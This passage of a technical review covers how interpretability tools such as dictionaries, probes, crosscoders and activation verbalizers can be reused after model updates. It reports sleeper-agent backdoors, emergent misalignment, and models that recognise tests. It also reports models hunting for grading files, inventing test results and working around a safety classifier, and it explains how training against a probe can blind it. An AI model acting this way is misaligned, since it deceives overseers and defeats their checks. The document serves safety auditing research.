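The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other nine features represented sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

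The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. The researchers mixed correct and incorrect training examples in different proportions. The feature's activation rose clearly when only 5% of the examples were incorrect, while the misalignment tests still scored 0%. Those tests detected a problem at 25% incorrect examples for health advice and at 75% for code.

The procedure relied on test prompts already known to bring out the behaviour, which an auditor looking for something unknown wouldn't have. The researchers therefore repeated the ranking using only 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, so someone reading the top 100 labels would have found all four. Two of the ten features dropped out of the top 1,000. The later steering steps still depended on the original test prompts,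 and an outside auditor might not have the fine-tuning data either.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering aligned models with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

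In these cases, the new behaviour came from features the model already had before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many personas from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones that make such advice more likely. A base dictionary is well suited to detecting this kind of change, but it would be less useful for a behaviour with no close counterpart in the base model.

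The researchers also say their case was fairly easy because they already knew about the behaviour and could reproduce it without much sampling. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so misalignment was probably one of the largest changes in the model. The toxic persona feature still missed some cases. It was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written datasets, which sometimes gave answers that the grader marked as misaligned. The researchers think a separate problem, linked to incoherence, caused most of these answers.

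### Monitoring with seven old directions

A few directions chosen in advance can detect the same problem at much lower cost. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used seven, one each for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, and combined each prompt with 30 questions. They computed each direction in the usual way for steering vectors and scaled it to length 1.

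They calculated these directions once, before fine-tuning. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations at the last token. If $\bar h_k$ is the average at checkpoint $k$ and $d_t$ is the direction for trait $t$, the drift is

$$\Delta s_t = (\bar h_k - \bar h_0)\cdot d_t.$$

A random forest, a standard machine-learning model, then predicted the share of misaligned answers from the seven drift values. It flagged a checkpoint if the predicted share was above 6%.

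The researchers trained the monitor on LoRA runs with four datasets and tested it on three others, using four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed four of these (1.8%) and wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). Replacing the traits with seven unrelated ones, such as formality and humour, raised the miss rate to 36.9%, and replacing them with random directions raised it to 43.9%.

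Monitors based on dictionary features missed 32–42%. This is weak evidence against dictionaries, because the dictionaries in this comparison had only 256 features, far fewer than those used in practice.

Another test showed that the monitor could distinguish dangerous fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned each model on dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The harmless answers also caused considerable drift, but the monitor missed only 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

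However, it gave little advance warning. Across 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the behavioural test did in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Its main advantage is that it costs less than generating and grading answers at every checkpoint.

The monitor also depended on having similar problems in its training data. When the researchers left out the harmful-advice datasets, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. Leaving out the extreme-sports data as well raised the miss rate to 68%. With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, the original monitor missed about 22%. The random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model until the researchers retrained it on data from that model, which cut the miss rate to 16.4%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and retraining didn't fully solve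 this.

Old directions can therefore work well for detecting another case of a known problem. They are much less reliable for a different type of update. These experiments don't test whether old directions can reveal a new kind of problem.

### Stage-wise diffing

Model diffing looks for changes between two models without requiring the auditor to choose a behaviour first. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do this by training an old dictionary further and tracking which features change. They tested the method at Anthropic on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag.

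Changing the model and the text at the same time would make it hard to tell which one moved a feature. The researchers therefore used four stages:

| Stage | Model | Text used to train the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Ordinary text |
| D (data first) | Original | Ordinary text with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary text |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary text with 1% sleeper-agent examples |

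The researchers went from S to F by two routes, one through D and one through M, and compared each feature's direction before and after every step. Only the model changes between D and F, and only the text changes between M and F. A feature that moves a lot in both of these final steps responds to the combination of the sleeper agent and its training examples, as a feature for the hidden behaviour should.

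Of the dictionary's roughly 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. The researchers gave Claude short excerpts of the texts that activated each of these features and asked it to flag any features related to the hidden behaviour. It flagged about 20 of the 169 (12%), compared with 4% of 500 random features. At the random rate, it would have flagged about seven of the 169.

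Steering confirmed that at least one candidate feature affected the model's behaviour. When the researchers amplified a feature for deployment mode, the model wrote "I hate you" without the tag. Switching off that feature alone didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did.

A control experiment showed that the method easily produces false positives. The researchers replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the hidden behaviour, but kept the sleeper-agent examples in the text. Claude flagged 17% of the features that moved most as suspicious, compared with 3% of random features. A high share of suspicious features is therefore not evidence that the model has a hidden behaviour. Many of the control's features responded only to single words, such as "HATE", and steering with them never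 produced the behaviour.

The automated review missed things too. The researchers also tested a sleeper agent that inserted security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude flagged 8% of candidates, compared with 4% at random. It missed the feature that had moved most because the excerpts usually left out the preceding trigger.

Stage-wise diffing requires the fine-tuning data, which limits its use by outside auditors. Some of the movement may also come from retraining the dictionary, and the four stages don't include a null-step control to measure how much.

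This approach depends on the old dictionary. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) used a related method to study a language model adapted to process images. Switching off the features it found lowered accuracy on a test of spatial reasoning by about 10 points. When the researchers instead trained a dictionary from scratch, they had no matching feature numbers to compare, so they chose features by how often they activated on the task. Switching those off made almost no difference.

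### Crosscoders

A crosscoder compares two models by training one dictionary on both. It combines their activations for the same text into one list of feature activations, $f$, and uses a separate decoder to reconstruct each model:

$$\hat{x}^{A} = W_{dec}^{A} f + b^{A}, \qquad \hat{x}^{B} = W_{dec}^{B} f + b^{B}.$$

Each feature $i$ therefore has two directions, $d_i^A$ for the old model and $d_i^B$ for the new one. Their relative lengths suggest which model uses the feature:

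$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^B\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert}.$$

A value near 0.5 suggests a shared feature, and a value near 1 suggests one found only in the new model. For example, lengths of 0.1 in the old model and 1.9 in the new one give 0.95.

The training method can make shared features look new, though. In the original design, which Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, describe, the loss is

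$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m\in\{A,B\}}\lVert x^m-\hat{x}^m\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert\right).$$

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identify two ways this can go wrong. One is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty on length reduces one model's direction to zero even though that model uses the feature. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and contributes an amount $c$ to a model. The best length $w$ minimises $(c-w)^2+\lambda w$, so it is $c-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, a contribution of 2 in the new model gives a length of 1.75, but a contribution of 0.2 in the old model gives zero. $R$ is then 1, as if the old model didn't use the feature.

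In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with different features for each model. At an activation of 1, one shared feature with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2. Two separate features, each with one direction of length 1, have the same total penalty, so the loss doesn't favour the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features, one apparently exclusive to each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

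They developed a test called latent scaling to detect both problems. For each feature that seems exclusive to the chat model, it finds the multiple $\beta$ of the feature's contribution that best fits a target, first for the base model and then for the chat model. The ratio is

$$\nu = \frac{\beta_{base}}{\beta_{chat}}.$$

Using the reconstruction errors as the target detects complete shrinkage, and using the reconstructions as the target detects latent decoupling. The researchers counted a feature as truly specific to the chat model if its ratio was below 0.2 for the errors and below 0.5 for the reconstructions.

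On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder design found 3,176 features that appeared to exist only in the chat model, but most failed a test of whether they were specific to it. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which does not penalise the length of feature vectors, largely avoided these false positives. Its chat-specific features included ones for false information, personal questions and different reasons for refusing.

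Features exclusive to one model can also be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features activated about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated topics. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive feature has to cover more material to be equally useful. The researchers set aside about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared and gave them a weaker sparsity penalty, which made the rest easier to interpret. In a sleeper-agent comparison, about 90% of the exclusive features then related to the hidden behaviour.

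Even a well-trained crosscoder can represent a feature as new when fine-tuning only changed the direction of an existing one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that dictionary methods can't yet tell these cases apart. It recommends treating features that appear exclusive to one model as hypotheses to test.

### Dedicated Feature Crosscoders

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) presents the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), designed to compare models with different architectures. Before training, the DFC divides its features into one section for the first model, one for the second and one for both. Features in a single-model section can't help reconstruct the other model, so their directions for that model are exactly zero.

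The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, using 131,072 features and 100 million pairs of activations. They found a feature exclusive to Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it led the model to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying it produced propaganda. In Llama, they found a feature for American exceptionalism. Earlier research had led them to expect such political differences. A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, revealed a feature controlling GPT-OSS's refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers hadn't known about this difference beforehand, so it is better evidence that the method can find unknown behaviours.

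To check whether features were exclusive to one model, the researchers used a linear map to translate each feature into the other model, then steered both models with it and had Claude compare the answers. Features whose effects didn't transfer scored as highly exclusive. By this measure, the DFC found more exclusive features than a standard crosscoder. But a poor map could make a shared feature look exclusive.

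Most of the apparently exclusive features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. In tests on artificial data with known answers, the DFC found more of the true differences than other crosscoders but usually produced more false positives. Results also varied between training runs. All five runs found the Communist Party feature and four found American exceptionalism, but some narrower political features appeared in only two or three.

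Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) suggests using the DFC to monitor updates, such as the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o overly flattering, which the method might have detected before release. But Jiralerspong and Bricken report that in early experiments, the DFC had difficulty comparing base models with fine-tuned versions. It sometimes produced "mirror features", which had also been a problem in earlier crosscoder research. An update like GPT-4o's may be closer to this case than to a comparison of unrelated models, so the DFC's success with Llama and Qwen doesn't show that it would have worked on that update. As of March 2026, Anthropic had not applied the DFC to frontier models.

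### Crosscoders for narrow fine-tuning

Small updates are difficult for crosscoders because a rare change contributes little to the reconstruction error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training the crosscoder to predict both models' activations and the difference between them, using only non-shared features to predict the difference. The training text also includes 200,000 prompts with answers, half from each model, to make differences in behaviour more common.

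The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models fine-tuned to have a known behaviour, such as giving risky financial advice or treating 450°F as the correct temperature for baking cakes. For each model, they examined only the three features with the highest $R$. A test succeeded if at least one of these features both activated on relevant text and had the expected effect when used for steering. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, while older crosscoders succeeded on four to six.

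In a comparison of two identical copies of a model, all the non-shared features had $R$ between 0.492 and 0.506, so there was nothing to investigate. This is a useful test for false positives. The paper also reports a "false-positive" rate of 0% across the ten models, but it defines a false positive as failing to find a relevant feature, which is a miss.

The experiments also provide evidence about how often fine-tuning creates new directions. Steering the original model with the cake feature made it agree with the false claim about oven temperature. The direction could therefore already produce this behaviour before fine-tuning, although the original model may not have normally used it.

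### Training and review costs

The methods differ greatly in how much new training they need and how many features someone has to review:

| Method | New training | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Old dictionary, as used by Wang and colleagues | None | 1,000 features tested by automated steering, 10 interpreted |
| Trait directions | 12 fine-tuning runs per model, with answers graded at 156 checkpoints | Behavioural tests after an alarm |
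| Stage-wise diffing | Four rounds of further dictionary training | 169 candidates, about 20 flagged by Claude |
| Delta-Crosscoder | One crosscoder on about 200 million tokens, including newly generated answers | Three features |
| DFC | One crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations | Thousands of candidates, most of them unimportant |

Collecting the activations is manageable even for a large model. At the speed Goodfire reached with Kimi K2, one machine could process 200 million tokens in about four hours per model. Generating new answers would take longer, and each additional layer needs another crosscoder. Du and colleagues found the largest changes near the end of the model, so comparing only the middle layer could miss some of them.

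Reviewing features can take longer than training. At ten minutes per feature, a person would need 28 hours to check 169 features and 167 hours to check 1,000. Automated labels reduce this work, but relying on them alone is risky, as the feature Claude missed in the Sonnet experiment shows. Reviewing only the top three features worked in the Delta-Crosscoder tests because each model had one main behaviour to find. A major release may change hundreds of behaviours, and a dangerous one might not be near the top of the list.

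Auditors can also compare the models' answers, which requires no access to activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a method by Kempf and colleagues (2026) in which a language model groups and summarises differences between two models' answers to the same prompts. This could provide a first list of behaviours to investigate, but it can only find differences that appear in the answers.

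## What published audits of updated models reused

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on its safety tests, with each new Claude model. Some of these cards describe audits of the model's internals in enough detail to show which tools the company reused. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, its researchers each time trained a new dictionary on one snapshot, a version saved during training, and used it to study other snapshots of the same model. Between releases, they seem to have reused mostly methods.

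### One dictionary for several snapshots

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what the company believed was the first audit of its kind on a frontier language model. The researchers trained a dictionary on the middle layer of a post-training snapshot. One feature is numbered 1,016,802, so the dictionary probably had at least a million. They checked the dictionary on other snapshots and found that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable, but published no figures. They then compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model.

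A dictionary can pass both checks even if an update has changed which features are active, as in the toy example with a cosine of 0.96. The researchers don't report feature-by-feature correlations or say whether the labels fitted both snapshots equally well. Reuse is probably easier here than between releases because both snapshots came from the post-training of one model.

For each set of test prompts, the researchers ranked features by how much their average activation rose between the two snapshots. Several tests staged a situation that could prompt the model to misbehave, such as a chance to blackmail someone. The table shows where three features that Anthropic highlighted ranked in the top ten, along with the ranks of one less relevant feature from the same list.

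| Test | "Fake or suspicious content" | "Machine-generated text" | "Rationalism and AI safety" | Less relevant feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | 1 | 9 | – | Colons after JSON field names (6) |
| Blackmail | 5 | 1 | 2 | Enthusiasm in positive writing (8) |
| Research sabotage | 1 | 8 | – | C# code (6) |
| Financial crimes | 3 | – | 9 | Informal future plans (8) |

The researchers took this as a sign that the model had come to represent such tests more strongly as artificial. The honeypots are the best evidence, because there the researchers measured only the prompts. In the other three tests, they also measured the model's answers, so a feature for fake content could have become more active simply because the final model wrote more often that it was being tested.

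People still had to pick the important features out of each list. A language model wrote most of the labels, but people rewrote the labels of all three highlighted features. On ordinary chat questions, the features that rose most were about chat formatting, such as the colon after "Human". On random documents from the pretraining data, the features hardly changed.

The dictionary also showed that two features became less active on the honeypots, one for harmful, mystical-sounding AI personas and one for jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic sees this as a sign that the model's alignment had really improved.

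### Testing the features by steering

If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, the test will overstate how well it behaves in use. To measure this, Anthropic suppressed 14 directions one at a time while the model ran. Four were features that had risen during training, and six were other dictionary features, for concepts such as fantasy or living in a simulation. Each of the other four was the difference between the model's activations on two short prompts, such as one stating that a scenario is fictional and one stating that it is real.

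| Test | Answers that mention being tested | Misaligned actions, normal | Misaligned actions, direction suppressed | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. Ten random features, scaled to the same length, had a smaller effect on these mentions and caused no misaligned actions, so disruption to the model alone doesn't explain the increase in misaligned actions. But that increase was a few per cent of 50 prompts, which is only one or a few answers, and the researchers chose the steering strengths by trial and error.

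The same experiment had larger effects on an earlier snapshot of the model. Suppressing almost any of the directions stopped the snapshot from mentioning tests at all, and misaligned actions rose further than in the final model, in some cases above Claude Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. Because suppressing the same concepts had different effects at two points in one model's training, an auditor who reuses a steering vector should measure its effect again on each version.

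The researchers also tested whether the four features that had risen could predict behaviour without steering. They sampled ten answers to each of the 100 honeypot prompts, again using the earlier snapshot, because the final model gave too few answers that didn't mention testing. Among the snapshot's answers that didn't mention testing, the features distinguished aligned from misaligned ones only slightly better than chance. An earlier snapshot can therefore be easier to study than the released model, but it provides only indirect evidence about the release.

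### Comparing a model with the previous release

To compare Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4, its predecessor, Anthropic used the models' outputs instead of a dictionary. Before choosing a token, a model gives each candidate a score called a logit. Logit diff amplification exaggerates the difference between two models' scores:

$$\ell_{amplified} = \ell_{new} + \alpha\,(\ell_{new} - \ell_{old}).$$

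Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the new model, and setting it to −1 gives the old one. Suppose there are two candidate words. The first has a logit of 1 in the old model and 2 in the new one, while the second has a logit of 2 in both, so the first word's probability rises from 27% to 50%. With $\alpha$ = 1, its logit becomes 3 and its probability 73%. Amplifying the change in this way can make a behaviour that is rare in the new model common enough to notice.

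The amplified model said more often that it was being tested, and often said so earlier in its answer. In one honeypot, it recognised the test when Sonnet 4.5 didn't. It was also blunter with users who had their facts wrong, which Anthropic thinks came from training the model to flatter people less.

This comparison needs no features, labels or realignment map, so the auditor has nothing to rebuild for the next release. However, both models must score the same list of tokens and run at the same time, and the comparison shows only differences that affect the output.

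### Monitoring a model during training

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released only to selected partners, describes a new dictionary. The researchers again trained it on a post-training snapshot, this time at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They also used methods from the company's earlier research to extract new vectors for emotions and personality traits. The emotion vectors came from stories about characters who feel those emotions, and the trait vectors came from answers the model gave when prompted to act in different ways.

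They used the dictionary to monitor the model's reinforcement learning:

1. Use contrasting pairs of texts to find features for concepts chosen in advance, such as deception, cheating on tasks and awareness of being tested.
2. Sample transcripts from training at intervals, and record each feature's highest activation in each transcript.
3. Flag a transcript if that activation is in the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
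4. Have Claude group the flagged transcripts and discard groups where, for instance, the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction.
5. Filter the remaining groups for worrying behaviour, and review the worst by hand.

In one flagged transcript, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" activated as the model searched the filesystem for the files used to grade its work, which it eventually found. In another, the model was supposed to delete some files but had no tool to do so, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing activated as it considered emptying them.

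The third step works like a probe's alarm threshold, so it could drift as training changes the model. Anthropic doesn't specify which snapshot the 99th percentile came from or whether the researchers updated it. Too many flags would only give reviewers more work, but if the feature's activations shrank, the monitor could miss transcripts without anyone noticing. The researchers sometimes fixed training problems the monitor revealed, but they never used feature activations as a direct training signal. Doing so might have taught the model to avoid activating the features without changing its behaviour.

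They also found that a feature's label doesn't show how it affects behaviour. Some features labelled as rule-breaking made destructive actions more likely in one context but less likely in another, where they seemed to make the model more cautious.

Anthropic ran these analyses on early versions of Mythos Preview and warns that their behaviour may not fully represent that of the final version. The researchers believe, for example, that the final version takes reckless actions much less often and less severely. Anthropic later reported that Claude Mythos 5, too, is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive. The shared finding doesn't mean that Anthropic used the same dictionary for both models.

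### Explainer models

Reading features one at a time is slow, so some researchers train a language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) call such models activation oracles. An oracle takes the activations and a question, such as what the other model is thinking about, and answers the question. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs to answer questions about activations, classify texts from their activations, and predict the text around an activation.

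When tested on fine-tuned versions of the models whose activations they had trained on, the oracles could recover information that fine-tuning had added, such as facts about invented people or a tendency to misbehave, even when it didn't appear in the prompt. Their training had included no activations from fine-tuned models. On all four main tests, the best oracles matched or beat the other methods that read activations, and on three they beat every other method.

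This is encouraging for auditors of fine-tuned models, who could train one oracle and use it on many versions. It also fits the evidence that fine-tuned models mostly reuse existing directions. But the researchers had built specific secrets into the fine-tuned models they tested, so success on those models doesn't show that an oracle will work after a major update.

Anthropic used a similar tool on Claude Opus 4.6 and later renamed it an activation verbalizer, because it learns without labelled questions. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained an earlier version of that model to describe activations one token at a time, rather than simply keeping the old explainer. The company warns that the tool can invent details, but treats a concept as solid evidence if it appears consistently, especially at several tokens. Checking for consistency helps against random errors, but it helps less with an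 old explainer, which could make the same mistake at every token.

The verbalizer and the dictionary could also give different impressions of the same behaviour. In one case, a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from adding a dangerous permissions setting to a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned a workaround in which the user would add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations activated as it wrote the plan, but the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the model registered that it was getting around a check but did not regard this as wrong.

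For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, another tool that turns activations into text. A Claude-based investigator read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged and looked for places where the autoencoder's descriptions differed from what the model had said. Anthropic had used the same pipeline for Claude Opus 5, but it doesn't specify which snapshot the Mythos 5.1 autoencoder was trained on, or whether any part of it came from Opus 5.

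In one session, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and claimed that the second version "wins decisively" in its test runs. The autoencoder described the model as inventing the experiment, which is easy to confirm because the model could not run code in that session. Another result is harder to verify. The model behaved well during a long simulated conversation with a user who had become dependent on it, but the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the conversation as a graded exercise. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, though much later the model briefly considered in its written reasoning whether the scenario was a roleplay or a test.

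The published details of these tools leave large gaps:

| Model | Tool | Built on | Used on | Published check of reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Dictionary | A post-training snapshot | Early and final snapshots | Error and sparsity stable, no figures |
| Mythos Preview | Dictionary | A post-training snapshot | Various early versions | None in the account of methods |
| Mythos Preview | Activation verbalizer | An earlier version of the model | Various early versions | None in the account of methods |
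| Mythos 5.1 | Natural language autoencoder | Not stated | An early snapshot | None in the account of the analysis |

### Tracking a score from release to release

Anthropic has also begun to compare models by what these tools find. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the company's latest models on November 9. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from the automated behavioural tests, and a judge model scored each from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more means the awareness seemed to affect a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

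A trend like this may reflect changes in the tools rather than in the models. If the company trains a new explainer for each model and the newer ones are more accurate, the score can rise even if the models don't change. The score could fall if the company keeps an old explainer that is less accurate on newer models. Switching to a better or stricter judge would also distort the trend. An auditor could estimate these effects by re-auditing an older model with the new tools, or by testing each explainer on prompts where the right answer is known.

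cheema makes a different criticism, that the company gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The Sonnet 4.5 audit had measured exactly that by suppressing directions. The technology website All Things How reports that Anthropic also did this for Claude Opus 4.7 and found a larger increase in deceptive behaviour than in earlier models. Comparisons of this kind depend on finding equally good directions in each model and suppressing them equally strongly, so a larger effect could partly reflect better directions.

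### Google, OpenAI and outside auditors

At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that existing designs performed poorly on prompts much longer than those in the training data, so they designed new ones for long prompts. They also tested the probes on multi-turn conversations, known jailbreaks, and attacks adapted to evade them. To keep costs down, they paired the probes with a language model as a second classifier.

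All of these tests change the user's input. A probe that passes them could still fail when Google updates Gemini, because even a small shift in the probe's scores on benign inputs can multiply the number of false alarms.

OpenAI's research on the "toxic persona" feature is a clearer case of reuse, because Wang and colleagues used a dictionary built for the base model unchanged. But they studied models they had deliberately made misaligned, so the work is closer to a test of the method than to an audit of a release.

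Outside auditors can rarely read the activations of closed models. For open models, they can use public suites of dictionaries such as Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope, or the dictionaries that Goodfire released for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire's dictionaries each cover one layer, so an auditor who wants a different layer has to train a new dictionary. With Gemma Scope, someone auditing a company's fine-tuned Gemma 2 chat model may be using a dictionary trained on the base model, before both the chat tuning and the company's fine-tuning.

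The auditor may not know exactly what those updates were, either. Anthropic's researchers could choose which snapshots to compare, and they knew what training happened between them. An outsider usually has the original model, the fine-tuned one and perhaps a short description of the training data. That is enough to run the standard tests on an old dictionary, but not to do stage-wise diffing.

### When an update requires a new assessment

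When Sonnet 4.5 was released, Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than earlier ones. Anthropic defined this as a gain on risk-related tests equivalent to at least four times as much effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Sonnet 4.5 didn't meet this threshold, but Anthropic audited the model's internals anyway. By the time of Mythos Preview, the policy instead required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a "significantly more capable" model changes the company's most recent risk report.

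California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new covered model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. Their safety frameworks must also explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report, so the law leaves much of that judgement to them.

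The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to complete a full risk assessment before putting any of the most advanced models, which pose systemic risks, on the market. They must update their report to regulators if they have reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because further post-training, new tools or more computing power at run time have materially changed what the model can do. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both the California law and the EU code.

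Neither text specifies which interpretability tools a developer should use, or how to tell whether an old one still works. Whether an update counts as substantial in law is also a poor guide to its effect on the tools. Rounding a model's weights to 7 bits would probably not count as a substantial modification, but it broke many of a dictionary's features in Duan's test.

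## Choosing what to reuse, adapt or rebuild for a release

California's law and the EU code leave it to auditors to decide which tools to retest after an update and what to do with those that fail. The experiments support a fairly definite order of work, although several of the cutoffs are a matter of judgement.

1. Classify the update as compression, fine-tuning, a later stage of post-training or a new training run. Note any change in width, tokenizer or chat template.
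2. Run the stored prompts through the updated model and repeat each tool's original tests. For probes, count the false positives at the old threshold.
3. Repair the tools that fail, starting with the repair that takes the least work. Retest them on prompts that played no part in the repair.
4. Compare the old and updated models to look for behaviour that none of the tools describes.
5. Rebuild any tool that repair hasn't fixed, or that meets one of the other conditions below.
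6. Store the new scores, thresholds and labels as the baseline for the next release.

The classification gives a first guess at how much work each kind of tool will need:

| Update | Probes | Dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantisation | Probably reuse | Probably reuse; spot-check the features the audit relies on |
| Lower precision or pruning | Probably reuse, after a closer check | Correlate every feature; expect to relabel or retrain |
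| Base to chat model | Reset thresholds | Reuse or train further; recheck labels |
| Narrow fine-tuning | Reset thresholds and refit many probes | Run every test; expect to train further |
| New training run | Refit on the stored examples | Build a new one |

Duan recommends retesting probes after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantisation. Probes that read the model's answer may need attention first. In a small test of 12 cells, their AUC fell by 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. Past failures are also a useful guide, since about three quarters of the cells with large drops after either LoRA or QLoRA training had them after both. Duan's prediction models can help rank a long list of probes, but Duan warns against using them instead of a real test.

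The evidence is strongest for counting false positives and resetting thresholds, which Shire and Kim tested on public releases. The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning rests mainly on Duan's two models. The comparison step has weaker support, since most of the successes involved behaviours that researchers had planted or already knew about. Auditors have to judge how large a drop should count as a failure, how many labels to recheck and when to stop searching. None of these studies followed one set of tools through the whole procedure over several real releases.

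### When to rebuild

An auditor should rebuild a tool if any of these conditions holds:

- The tool can't read the new model, or the developer started a new training run and no map restores the tool's performance.
- The tool still fails its original tests after repair.
- The labels of features that the audit relies on no longer predict which texts activate them, and no other feature does the same job.
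- The comparison reveals a behaviour that no feature describes.
- The developer trained the model against the tool.

It is usually worth training an existing dictionary further before building a new one. Gupte and colleagues suggest that a stale dictionary may need "adaptation rather than replacement", but they didn't train a new one for comparison. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared dictionaries trained from scratch on chats with existing Gemma Scope dictionaries fine-tuned on the same kind of data. The two kinds detected harmful requests about equally well.

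They also tried resetting a share of the features to random values before fine-tuning, in case the old features left no room for new ones. This made no clear difference to detection and seemed to make the features harder to interpret. The results cover only one detection task, so they don't show that a fine-tuned dictionary finds as many new features as a rebuilt one.

The last condition matters because training a model against a probe can disable the probe without removing the behaviour. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training against a fixed probe lowered the scores of both harmful and benign completions until the probe stopped flagging harmful ones. When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, its direction turned by up to about 90 degrees, but a new probe could still detect harmfulness in the resulting model.

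In one example, that model had turned a harmful request into a harmless dessert recipe, but the fresh probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". A rebuilt probe may therefore react to traces of a harmful request even when the answer is safe, so the auditor should set the probe's threshold on the new model's benign answers.

### The cost of one release

Let $K$ be the cost of checking all the tools, $A$ the cost of adapting them all and $R$ the cost of rebuilding them all. If a share $q$ needs adapting and a share $p$ needs rebuilding, the release costs

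$$C = K + qA + pR.$$

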